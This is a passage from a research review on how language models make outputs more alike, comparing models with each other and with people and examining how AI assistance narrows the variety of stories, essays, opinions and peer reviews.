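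The high scores for meaning call for caution because the random answers mostly respond to other requests, a weakness in the scale that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. The raw embedding distances give a different impression. They average 0.101 between two answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from two different models. Switching models therefore gives a user answers about 74% further apart than asking the same model again, although neither distance is large.

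Embeddings are also an imperfect guide to what people notice. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Their ratings of meaning correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with a sentence-by-sentence comparison. The answers in one pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852 but differed in their definitions and structure, and people rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5.

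The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared three years of models on 100 Infinity-Chat requests and on a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Using embeddings, they found a significant fall in variety. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that the embedding distance between models fell by 10%. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, and models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

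Individual models became more repetitive. The distance between answers from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models moved closer in general content but further apart in many details, so it is too simple to say that models are becoming more alike. These trends may partly reflect which versions Qiu and colleagues compared, because the families differed in size from year to year.

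### Why separately built models might agree

Jiang and colleagues did not establish why models agree. One likely cause is that developers train them on much of the same text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) provides evidence of a large overlap, although KQED's report describes the models as using different training data. The paper tested how much of various books models from three companies could reproduce word for word after fine-tuning. The amount reproduced from each book correlated at 0.90 or higher between models, and the models had largely memorised the same words. The companies do not publish their full training data, but they probably all used many of the same books.

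Shared training text could give models the same associations before any post-training. When Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models in an assistant's tone, all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For hope, the most common comparisons were a light, a candle and a lighthouse, which express much the same idea. But for nostalgia they were a time machine, a blanket and a ghost, so models with similar training can still differ.

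*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looks for similarities between models outside creative writing. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping data, preference tuning and similar designs as possible causes. However, these correlations are weak evidence of a shared cause, because the paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. If half the questions resolved to yes and two forecasters independently picked random probabilities between 0 and 1, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75.

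Post-training probably makes different models' answers more similar. For example, OLMo 3's usual image for time changed from a thief in the base model to a river in the chat versions. One possible reason is *synthetic text*, meaning training examples written by other models, which may pass on the images those models use most. Jiang and colleagues warn that using several models to write the examples may not add much variety if those models already give similar answers.

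Fortier and colleagues tested how easily fine-tuning examples can change the image a model uses most often in metaphors for a topic. They trained Llama's base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics, then added one metaphor for each of five topics. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1% to 12%. When it used a food image, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt the new image.

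They conclude that fine-tuning mostly amplifies preferences from pretraining. But when they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training data, the model did learn it. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, many of them written by other models, so a metaphor those models often use could easily appear more than seven times. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that synthetic text spreads habits from one company's models to another's.

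Preference tuning may also make models' answers more similar. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. But the models also came to differ more in their use of headings and in their opening and closing phrases. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so some of the convergence may come from similar training recipes. Models from companies that use different preference data might not converge as much during preference tuning.

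## Are models more alike than people are?

*Artificial Hivemind* compared models with one another but not with people. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave 22 models and 102 people the same three verbal tests to compare the two groups.

In the Alternative Uses Task, test-takers list up to ten uses for an everyday object, such as using a book as a doorstop or a fly swatter. In Forward Flow, they start from one word and give the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for about 20 words. A sample chain in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* runs from fire to candle, wax, hair, comb, honey and bee. In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible.

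Wenger and Kenett scored originality with word embeddings. A use for an object scores higher the further its words lie from the object's name. A Forward Flow chain scores higher the further each word lies from the earlier ones, and a list of ten nouns scores higher the further they lie from one another. To measure variety, they embedded each respondent's whole answer and took the distance (one minus the cosine) between different respondents. The preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gives these averages:

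| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two tests and slightly less original on the third. But on all three, the models' answers were much more alike than people's answers were, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

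### How good answers can make a narrow set

The originality score rewards answers whose words are far from the prompt or from one another. The alternative-uses version gives less weight to words that are common across all the answers, but no version directly penalises popular ideas, so an answer can score well even if many respondents gave it. Suppose seven models all suggest turning a fork into a wind chime, while seven people suggest seven plainer uses, such as mashing a banana. Each model may outscore each person, even though the models produced only one idea between them and the people produced seven. Someone who needs a single idea loses nothing by asking a model, but if many people ask, they may all get the same idea.

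Beating the average person is also a fairly low bar. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people and found that some models can beat the human average on the Divergent Association Task. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports that all 14 models tested beat the average person on an alternative uses test, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the top 10% of human answers.

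### Shared families, answer format and temperature

Models from one developer might resemble each other and inflate the result, so the main comparison includes only seven models, each from a different company. They make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the preprint's tiny p-values overstate how certain the result is. But the gap is large and appears on every test.

A separate check compared five versions of Meta's Llama on alternative uses. Their average distance was 0.441, not significantly different from the 0.445 for unrelated models. On this test, switching companies added hardly any more variety than switching between versions of Llama. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, says the published study found that models from one company were even more alike, but the preprint's averages give that little support.

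Answer format had a larger effect. The first prompt led models to write longer phrases than people did, which could make their answers look alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded it until the models gave about as many one-word answers as people, and the distance between models rose from 0.427 to 0.459. When they compared only one-word answers, the distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. Wenger and Kenett call the effect of format small in their preprint. That seems to understate it, although comparing only one-word answers also excluded every idea that takes more than one word to express.

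The instructions also asked people for "creative uses" of the object, but asked the models only for uses. Wenger and Kenett did test system prompts that asked for creativity. The strongest one demanded bold, original answers and promised the model $200 for the highest score. It raised the distance between models to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap with people. Even a prompt that asked for "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" answers raised it to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from any departure from the standard "helpful assistant" prompt.

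Raising the temperature worked less well. According to Dolan, it made the answers more varied, but they soon turned into gibberish that no longer followed the instructions.

### One model against eight people

NoveltyBench compares people with repeated answers from a single model. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models for ten answers to each prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 distinct answers per prompt, and GPT-4o averaged 2.9. Larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers. Google's Gemma 2, for example, averaged 5.7 in its smallest version and 3.0 in its largest.

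On the 100 prompts that eight of the researchers also answered, the researchers' answers varied more than those of most of the models. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five of GPT-4o's printed answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, people gave answers that included Jumpy, Oolong, Teazle and Greg, while GPT-4o gave Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist.

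Rephrasing the prompt or telling the model to be original increased variety only a little. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one brought Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly level with the eight people.

It is unclear whether a model's answers should vary as much as a group's. One person asked eight times for the best car would probably name the same car each time, and nobody would call that a defect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much variety users want. The comparison with a group makes more sense when millions of people ask the same model, because they would otherwise have asked different friends.

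### Simulated populations

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents need a realistic group, in which members differ from each other rather than all giving a varying mix of the same answers. Researchers can't tell which is happening from the variety of the pooled answers.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated differences between people from inconsistency within one person. They asked each of 150 simulated people twice which color went with each of 199 words. For each word, they measured the distance between one simulated person's two answers, the distance between different simulated people's answers, and the gap between those two distances. A large gap indicates a population of distinct individuals. Real people had scored 15.82 on this measure in an earlier study.

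A second task was to judge which of two items was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing from the pattern of answers. Among real people, that probability was 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians.

Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference tuning. They simulated individuals by raising the temperature, by describing a person ("You are a [race] [gender] from [hometown]..."), or by putting an unrelated sentence or scrambled words before the question.

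No model's answers about colors were nearly as varied as people's. The preference-tuned version of a model was usually at least as uniform as the version without it, though the Gemma models broke this pattern when the temperature changed. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), the researchers' own summary, notes that a few models without preference tuning reached the human level on the similarity task, but it also concludes that no model approaches human-like diversity. Unrelated and scrambled text increased variety more than the descriptions of people did. This suggests that the descriptions barely gave the models different points of view, and that much of the variety from the other method was noise.

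The models were small, and their color task was slightly different from the one people did. People clicked on one of 88 color samples, whereas the models had to write a six-digit color code. Comparing the models within each pair avoids that problem, so the evidence about preference tuning is stronger than the evidence about how far the models are from people.

### Chat models and web search

For factual questions, the realistic alternative to a chat model is often a search engine. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 models with the top 40 Google results on 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. The researchers asked each model about each topic in 200 ways, such as by requesting an essay, and collected 1.7 million answers. Another model split these into 70 million claims, and a language-inference classifier grouped claims that entailed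 each other. The score is the effective number of different claims per topic.

Search averaged 3,110 for variety, about 19% higher than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. Most models scored far lower. They averaged about 940 when answering from memory, and giving them passages from search results added about 660. Smaller models again scored higher than larger ones.

Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, Wright and colleagues trimmed the models' samples until they were equally complete. The search sample was usually less complete to begin with, so its true lead is probably larger. However, the score counts false and trivial claims the same as important ones. Forty web pages also have dozens of authors, and few people read them all. The result compares what a population of searchers could find with what a population of chatbot users could find.

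Wright and colleagues also found that variety had risen over about three years in every model family except Qwen, with some of the largest gains in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. Patel and colleagues, however, used embeddings to compare responses to open-ended requests and found that variety had fallen. These findings could both be true, since a model can include more facts about the Berlin Wall while its metaphors become more predictable.

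The gains varied by subject. Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia, and for five of them the answers reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language one. No country showed the reverse. All the prompts were in English, so people who ask in another language may get a different mix.

### Models that are more varied than people

The main evidence against a general rule comes from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a study from September 2026. It measures variety by *collisions*. If a source gives answer a with probability p(a), two independent answers match with probability

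$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided by the human C. If people split evenly between yes and no, their C is 0.5. A model that says yes 90% of the time has a C of 0.82, so R is 1.64 and the model is too uniform. If people split 90 to 10 and the model splits evenly, R is 0.61 and the model is too varied.

Four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, role-played members of demographic groups and answered 473 questions from three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, the median R lay between 1.61 and 2.92, which means their answers were about one-third to two-thirds as varied as people's. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level.

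The pattern changed on CodeNet, a collection of programming problems with human solutions. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so here C is the average similarity of their structure. Both Gemma models were again less varied than people, but both Qwen models were more varied, and the four models' median R values ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The human programs had all passed their tests, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of Qwen's extra variety may be mistakes. On another set of programming problems, mistakes accounted for most of the variety in OLMo 3's base model.

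The paper also explains why imperfect training can err in either direction. Let b(a) be the average error in the model's probability for answer a over many training runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - 1 = \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance between runs} + \sum_a b(a)^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)\Big]$$

The first two terms can only make a model look more uniform. For example, if one run gives a 60/40 split and another gives 40/60, their average is an even split, which has a C of 0.5, but each run has a C of 0.52. The last term is negative when the model gives people's favourite answers too little probability, and it can outweigh the other two.

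With enough training on human answers, both kinds of error shrink. The paper proves that the difference between the two values of C is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that closely imitates people's answers must also come close to their variety. In the experiments, supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 survey answers brought the median R within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. On CodeNet, it moved all four models towards 1, some from above and others from below. Small training sets could increase the error. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B started near the human level and rose to an R of 2.22 before it recovered.

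A model with an R of 1 can still be unrepresentative. If 70% of people say yes and 70% of the model's answers are no, R is exactly 1. The four models also have no more than about 4 billion parameters each, so the study does not show how varied the answers of large commercial models are. It does refute the idea that a language model's answers must be less varied than people's, and it suggests that supervised fine-tuning mostly copies whatever variety the examples contain rather than reducing it.

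### Finding answers that people wrote

That remedy needs thousands of genuine human answers, and so does any fair comparison between models and people. Psychologists usually recruit volunteers through online platforms, and many of these volunteers now use chatbots. Some use them only to translate the instructions or polish their own wording, while others hand the whole study to an AI agent, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). A later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, describes a pilot study on the platform Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This may indicate chatbot use but doesn't prove it.

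The share of respondents flagged varies widely between survey platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports on a five-minute survey run on both Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. Its checks flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports failure rates of 6% to 41% across seven platforms on tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% among people who took the tests in person.

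If volunteers paste in similar chatbot answers, people will look more alike than they are, and the gap between people and models will look too small. This error grows quickly with the share of participants who use a chatbot, because it depends mainly on pairs in which both answers came from one. Such pairs make up less than 1% of all pairs when 8% of participants use a chatbot, about 17% when 41% do, and about 70% when 83.7% do.

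Wenger and Kenett recruited participants through Prolific, so chatbot use at the lower rate would hardly have changed their result, and it would probably have made the gap smaller. They also compared their participants with people in studies from before 2022. The new participants' answers were more varied on two tests and less varied on the alternative uses test, so the comparison shows no consistent sign of chatbot use.

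Older data avoid the problem but cannot cover new questions. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by answering the NoveltyBench prompts themselves, but this limited their human sample to only eight colleagues. Recruiting people in person is safer than either, but it lacks the speed and low cost that drew researchers to online platforms.

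## Stories and essays written with a model's help

People who write with a repetitive model won't necessarily write the same things. If all users get the same shipwreck story from a model, one may move it to a spaceship and another may keep only the last line. Users can also ask for different things, or reject all the model's suggestions.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people wrote a short story and 400 wrote a product pitch for a camera. Half of each group could use OpenAI's GPT5-Mini as much as they liked. In the story task, 91% of the people with access asked it for at least one complete draft. Across both tasks, the model's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, as measured by embeddings, than the texts these people submitted. Editing and further requests restored much of the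 variety, but not all of it. On 19 of 28 embedding comparisons, the submitted texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote without the model.

Most people kept either a lot of the model's wording or very little. In the story task, the half who kept the least wrote stories that were generally as varied as those written without AI, while the other half's stories were much more alike. But people chose how much to keep, and those with unusual ideas may have had less use for the model's, so this doesn't prove that keeping less of its text causes variety. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more.

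### Story ideas from GPT-4

The best-known experiment gave writers much less freedom. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

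The table compares the two AI groups with the people who worked alone. "Usefulness" combines how well a story suited young readers, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to take it on.

| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

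The stories people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points on the 100-point similarity scale. The increases in similarity are tiny on the full scale but equal about 11% and 9% of that range. This comparison is a rough guide to their size, since a range depends on the most extreme stories.

The least creative writers gained the most from AI ideas. Before writing, all participants took the Divergent Association Task, which measures creativity by asking people to list unrelated words. High scorers gained almost nothing from the AI ideas, but among low scorers, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, bringing them level with the high scorers' stories.

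Some of the convergence may come from the design of the experiment, in which everyone with the same topic drew ideas from the same fixed prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas, and concludes that the convergence may result from this shared set-up and that more varied prompts can reduce it.

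### A base model and a tuned one

If post-training makes models repetitive, people's writing should lose less variety when they use a base model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested this with 38 freelance writers, who wrote 300 argumentative essays on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with its RLHF-trained model text-davinci-003. Both models offered five possible continuations whenever the writer asked.

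Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of main points, then measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone, 0.158 with the base model and 0.166 with the tuned model. Only the tuned model's increase, about 8%, was statistically significant.

With either model, the writers accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the model supplied about a third of the text. But the tuned model's five suggestions were more alike, with an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the other model. The sentences that writers typed themselves were about equally varied with both models. The loss of variety therefore came mainly from text the tuned model supplied, and the writers did not seem to start imitating it, at least within a single session.

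This is fairly direct evidence that post-training affects what people write, although the experiment can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference tuning. The tuned model was also newer, so post-training may not be the only difference between the two models. Both this experiment and Doshi and Hauser's are early, and companies have since replaced the models they used.

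### Who supplies the idea

More recent experiments suggest that variety depends on which part of the work people hand over to a model. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 native and non-native English speakers for metaphors about experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone, a second saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and a third thought of their own metaphors while GPT-4o only suggested ways to explain them.

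The table shows how close the metaphors in each group lay to the group's average, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly more alike when AI supplied them, but not when people supplied their own. However, when Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, the group that supplied its own metaphors had also converged, by about as much as the group that got them from AI. People who keep their own ideas can still express them in similar ways.

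In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a different person or AI agent handle each stage of a story, from planning and writing to reviewing and revising. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories varied less. When a person planned the story and AI did the rest, the stories varied more and were rated as creative as the all-AI stories. Having a person revise the story also added variety, but lowered the creativity ratings. Having a person write or review the draft added much less variety.

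*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) also found that stories became more alike in genre when people only approved the AI's work. It found no significant rise in similarity when people helped with the ideas and outlines. Genre is a coarse measure, though, because two very different stories can both be fantasy.

Planning before using AI does not fully preserve variety. Jo and Raghavan gave their story writers up to five minutes to plan before the AI became available, and the finished stories were still more alike than those of people who worked alone. Unlike the planners in Li and colleagues' experiment, these writers could abandon their plan for a ready-made draft.

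### Indian and American writers

Autocomplete gives users even less control than a chatbot, since they can't ask for a different style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

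The suggestions made up about half the text of the Indian participants' essays and 42% of the Americans'. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. With AI, the Indian essays were 0.22 standard deviations closer to the American ones, and the American essays were 0.12 closer to the Indian ones. Both groups may have moved towards GPT-4o's style, which was probably already closer to American writing.

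The change went beyond the choice of topic. A classifier that guessed the writer's country from the leave requests, which rarely call for cultural references, was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the drop, because errors fell by a similar amount for writers from both countries. In the paper's examples, an Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who used the suggestions wrote of "happiness and warmth".

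There is less evidence that people changed their preferences. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it, but these numbers are too small to show much. The significance tests on similarity also overstate the strength of the evidence, as in Wenger and Kenett's comparison of models, because they treat 6,960 overlapping pairs of essays as independent. Jo and Raghavan use a method that accounts for the overlap.

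### College application essays

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements that 372,793 college applicants wrote before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, even though people might rely less on AI when they write about themselves and a lot depends on the result. The first version of the study, *Impersonal Statements*, found the same pattern among 83,160 applicants. In the larger study, ideas became more alike both within each essay and between essays, and the trends were strongest among applicants from minority groups.

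A before-and-after comparison can't identify who used a chatbot, and admissions also changed in other ways. For example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which may have affected what applicants wrote about. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an intermediate version, reports checks that ruled out earlier trends and the pandemic as explanations. The best evidence that AI caused the change comes from three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. Some participants were applicants from the main study.

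OLMo 3's stories changed in the same way during post-training. Similarly, in Jo and Raghavan's story task, the finished AI-assisted stories were about as varied in wording as unassisted ones but less varied when measured by embeddings. An admissions officer who looks for repeated phrases could therefore miss the loss of variety.

### The size of the average effect

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity when people used AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted text would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted text about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would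 be 50%.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated that AI reduced variety by much more, 0.86 standard deviations. But it used only six results from four studies, two of them from Doshi and Hauser, and the estimate falls to 0.66 without the most extreme result. The newer figure is based on far more evidence and is probably the better estimate.

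*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in looser tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip, possibly because people rely more on a model's suggestions when they need a specific solution. The average effect may also not apply to other ways of using AI, since existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users (*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, 2026).

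De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at studies that gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI. The participants' ideas still tended to be more alike, which suggests that people carry over some of what they saw. Only a few studies tested this, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary.

### Does each writer gain while the group loses?

Doshi and Hauser compare their findings to a *social dilemma*, in which people each do what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. If AI ideas earn a writer better ratings, the writer has a reason to keep using them. Each new user makes stories as a whole a little more alike, which mostly harms other people.

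It is uncertain how much AI improves the quality of creative writing. Holzner and colleagues found that AI raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations on average, but by only 0.05 in creative writing, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Doshi and Hauser's writers did not rate their own stories any higher when they had access to AI ideas, so they may not have noticed the improvement. Speed may be a stronger incentive to use AI. Agarwal and colleagues' participants finished 30% to 35% sooner with autocomplete.

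Writers can also gain from AI without making ideas less varied. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, native speakers who used AI only for the explanation earned ratings about three points higher on a 100-point scale, and their metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people without AI. Non-native speakers saw no significant gain this way, so they had more reason to let AI supply the metaphor. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks that mixed people and AI produced more creative stories over successive rounds and ended with more variety than networks of only people or only AI. These results suggest that the dilemma depends on how people use AI, though they do not refute it.

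It is also unclear how much the loss of variety harms the group, because these experiments measure similarity and not whether readers are worse off. A slightly narrower range of stories may still offer readers plenty of choice, whereas a company that needs one unusual idea could suffer from a small loss of variety. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that subtle effects become important when very many people use similar systems. But two AI-assisted texts are no more alike on average among a million users than among a hundred. The overall loss grows when a larger share of people use AI, or when they keep more of its text.

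Rewards for originality could offset some of this loss of variety. Jo and Raghavan promised some participants a bonus for standing out and others a bonus for technical quality. Among people who used AI for the product pitch, those rewarded for originality wrote significantly more varied texts on six of seven embedding measures, but their texts were still less varied than those written by people working alone. The difference was not significant for stories. Such rewards work only if judges can recognise originality, and the college essays give some reason to doubt that they can. Raters found the later essays more creative because the wording was varied, even when they considered many essays together and could have noticed that the ideas were alike.

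## What models do to opinions on contested questions

When people let a chat model write about a disputed question, their texts can become more alike in two ways. They may all argue for the same side, which gives that side more advocates, or they may all avoid taking a side, which leaves every side with fewer. Most measures of variety don't distinguish between these outcomes, so researchers have to check what position each text takes. OLMo 3's large loss of variety on value-laden prompts, for example, could reflect either one.

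### Essays that stay neutral

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people let the model write less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 were heavy users.

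Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. That is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

Access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral without it. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays fail to convey what users think, but their pre-task questionnaire asked about writing and AI, not about money. A neutral essay can also be sincere, since a person may well believe that money helps only up to a point.

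The chat logs are some evidence that the model contributed. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the model began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". This participant borrowed arguments from the answer but still wrote an essay in favour of money. Light users' essays were spread about as widely as the unaided ones, while heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people who had worked alone.

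### Edits that change the argument

A more careful writer might finish a draft and ask a model only to edit it. To test the effect of this approach, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

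The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, as measured by embeddings. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, kept the conclusion but changed the reason to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, so the sentence no longer makes sense. In a general revision, GPT-5 mini reduced another student's list of objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect.

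Both edits favour self-driving cars, so they are examples of convergence on a position, not on neutrality. Abdulhai and colleagues say the models' revisions tend to support the technology, but they base this on examples and don't count how many conclusions changed. That number can't be worked out from the embeddings, because changes in tone also affect them. In the general revisions, the models added positive words and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which made the essays less personal whatever their position.

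The edits were also less limited than their names suggest. The prompt for "minimal" edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The grammar prompt included the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as language. Without those comments, the shift from grammar edits was only about a third as large. Measured with one embedding model, the shift fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini. Much of the "grammar-only" change therefore probably came from models acting on the comments. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections should expect a much smaller change in meaning, though there may still be some.

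### Judgements in peer review

Experts with a reputation to protect might use models more carefully. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence of this in reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, had used his company's detection software to identify 15,899 reviews as fully AI-written. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by a model, so differences between papers can't explain differences between the two kinds of review.

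According to the paper's abstract, AI-written reviews gave scores a full point higher than human-written ones. But its results section gives averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human reviews, a gap of only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) also puts the human average at about 4.1. The one-point gap it reports is between the scores AI reviews gave to human-written papers and to AI-written ones.

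The reviews differed more in what they praised and criticised. These are the shares of reviews that named each point among their main strengths or weaknesses, worked out from the paper's figures:

| Point named | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Poor scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

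Emi argues that the higher scores show that reviewers let AI judge the papers, because reviewers who used it only to phrase their own judgement would have given the same scores as everyone else. The scores could also be higher because lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, but that would not explain why the AI reviews paid more attention to scalability. If many reviewers let AI judge for them, the standards for published research could change without anyone deciding to change them.

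### ChatGPT essays on philanthropy

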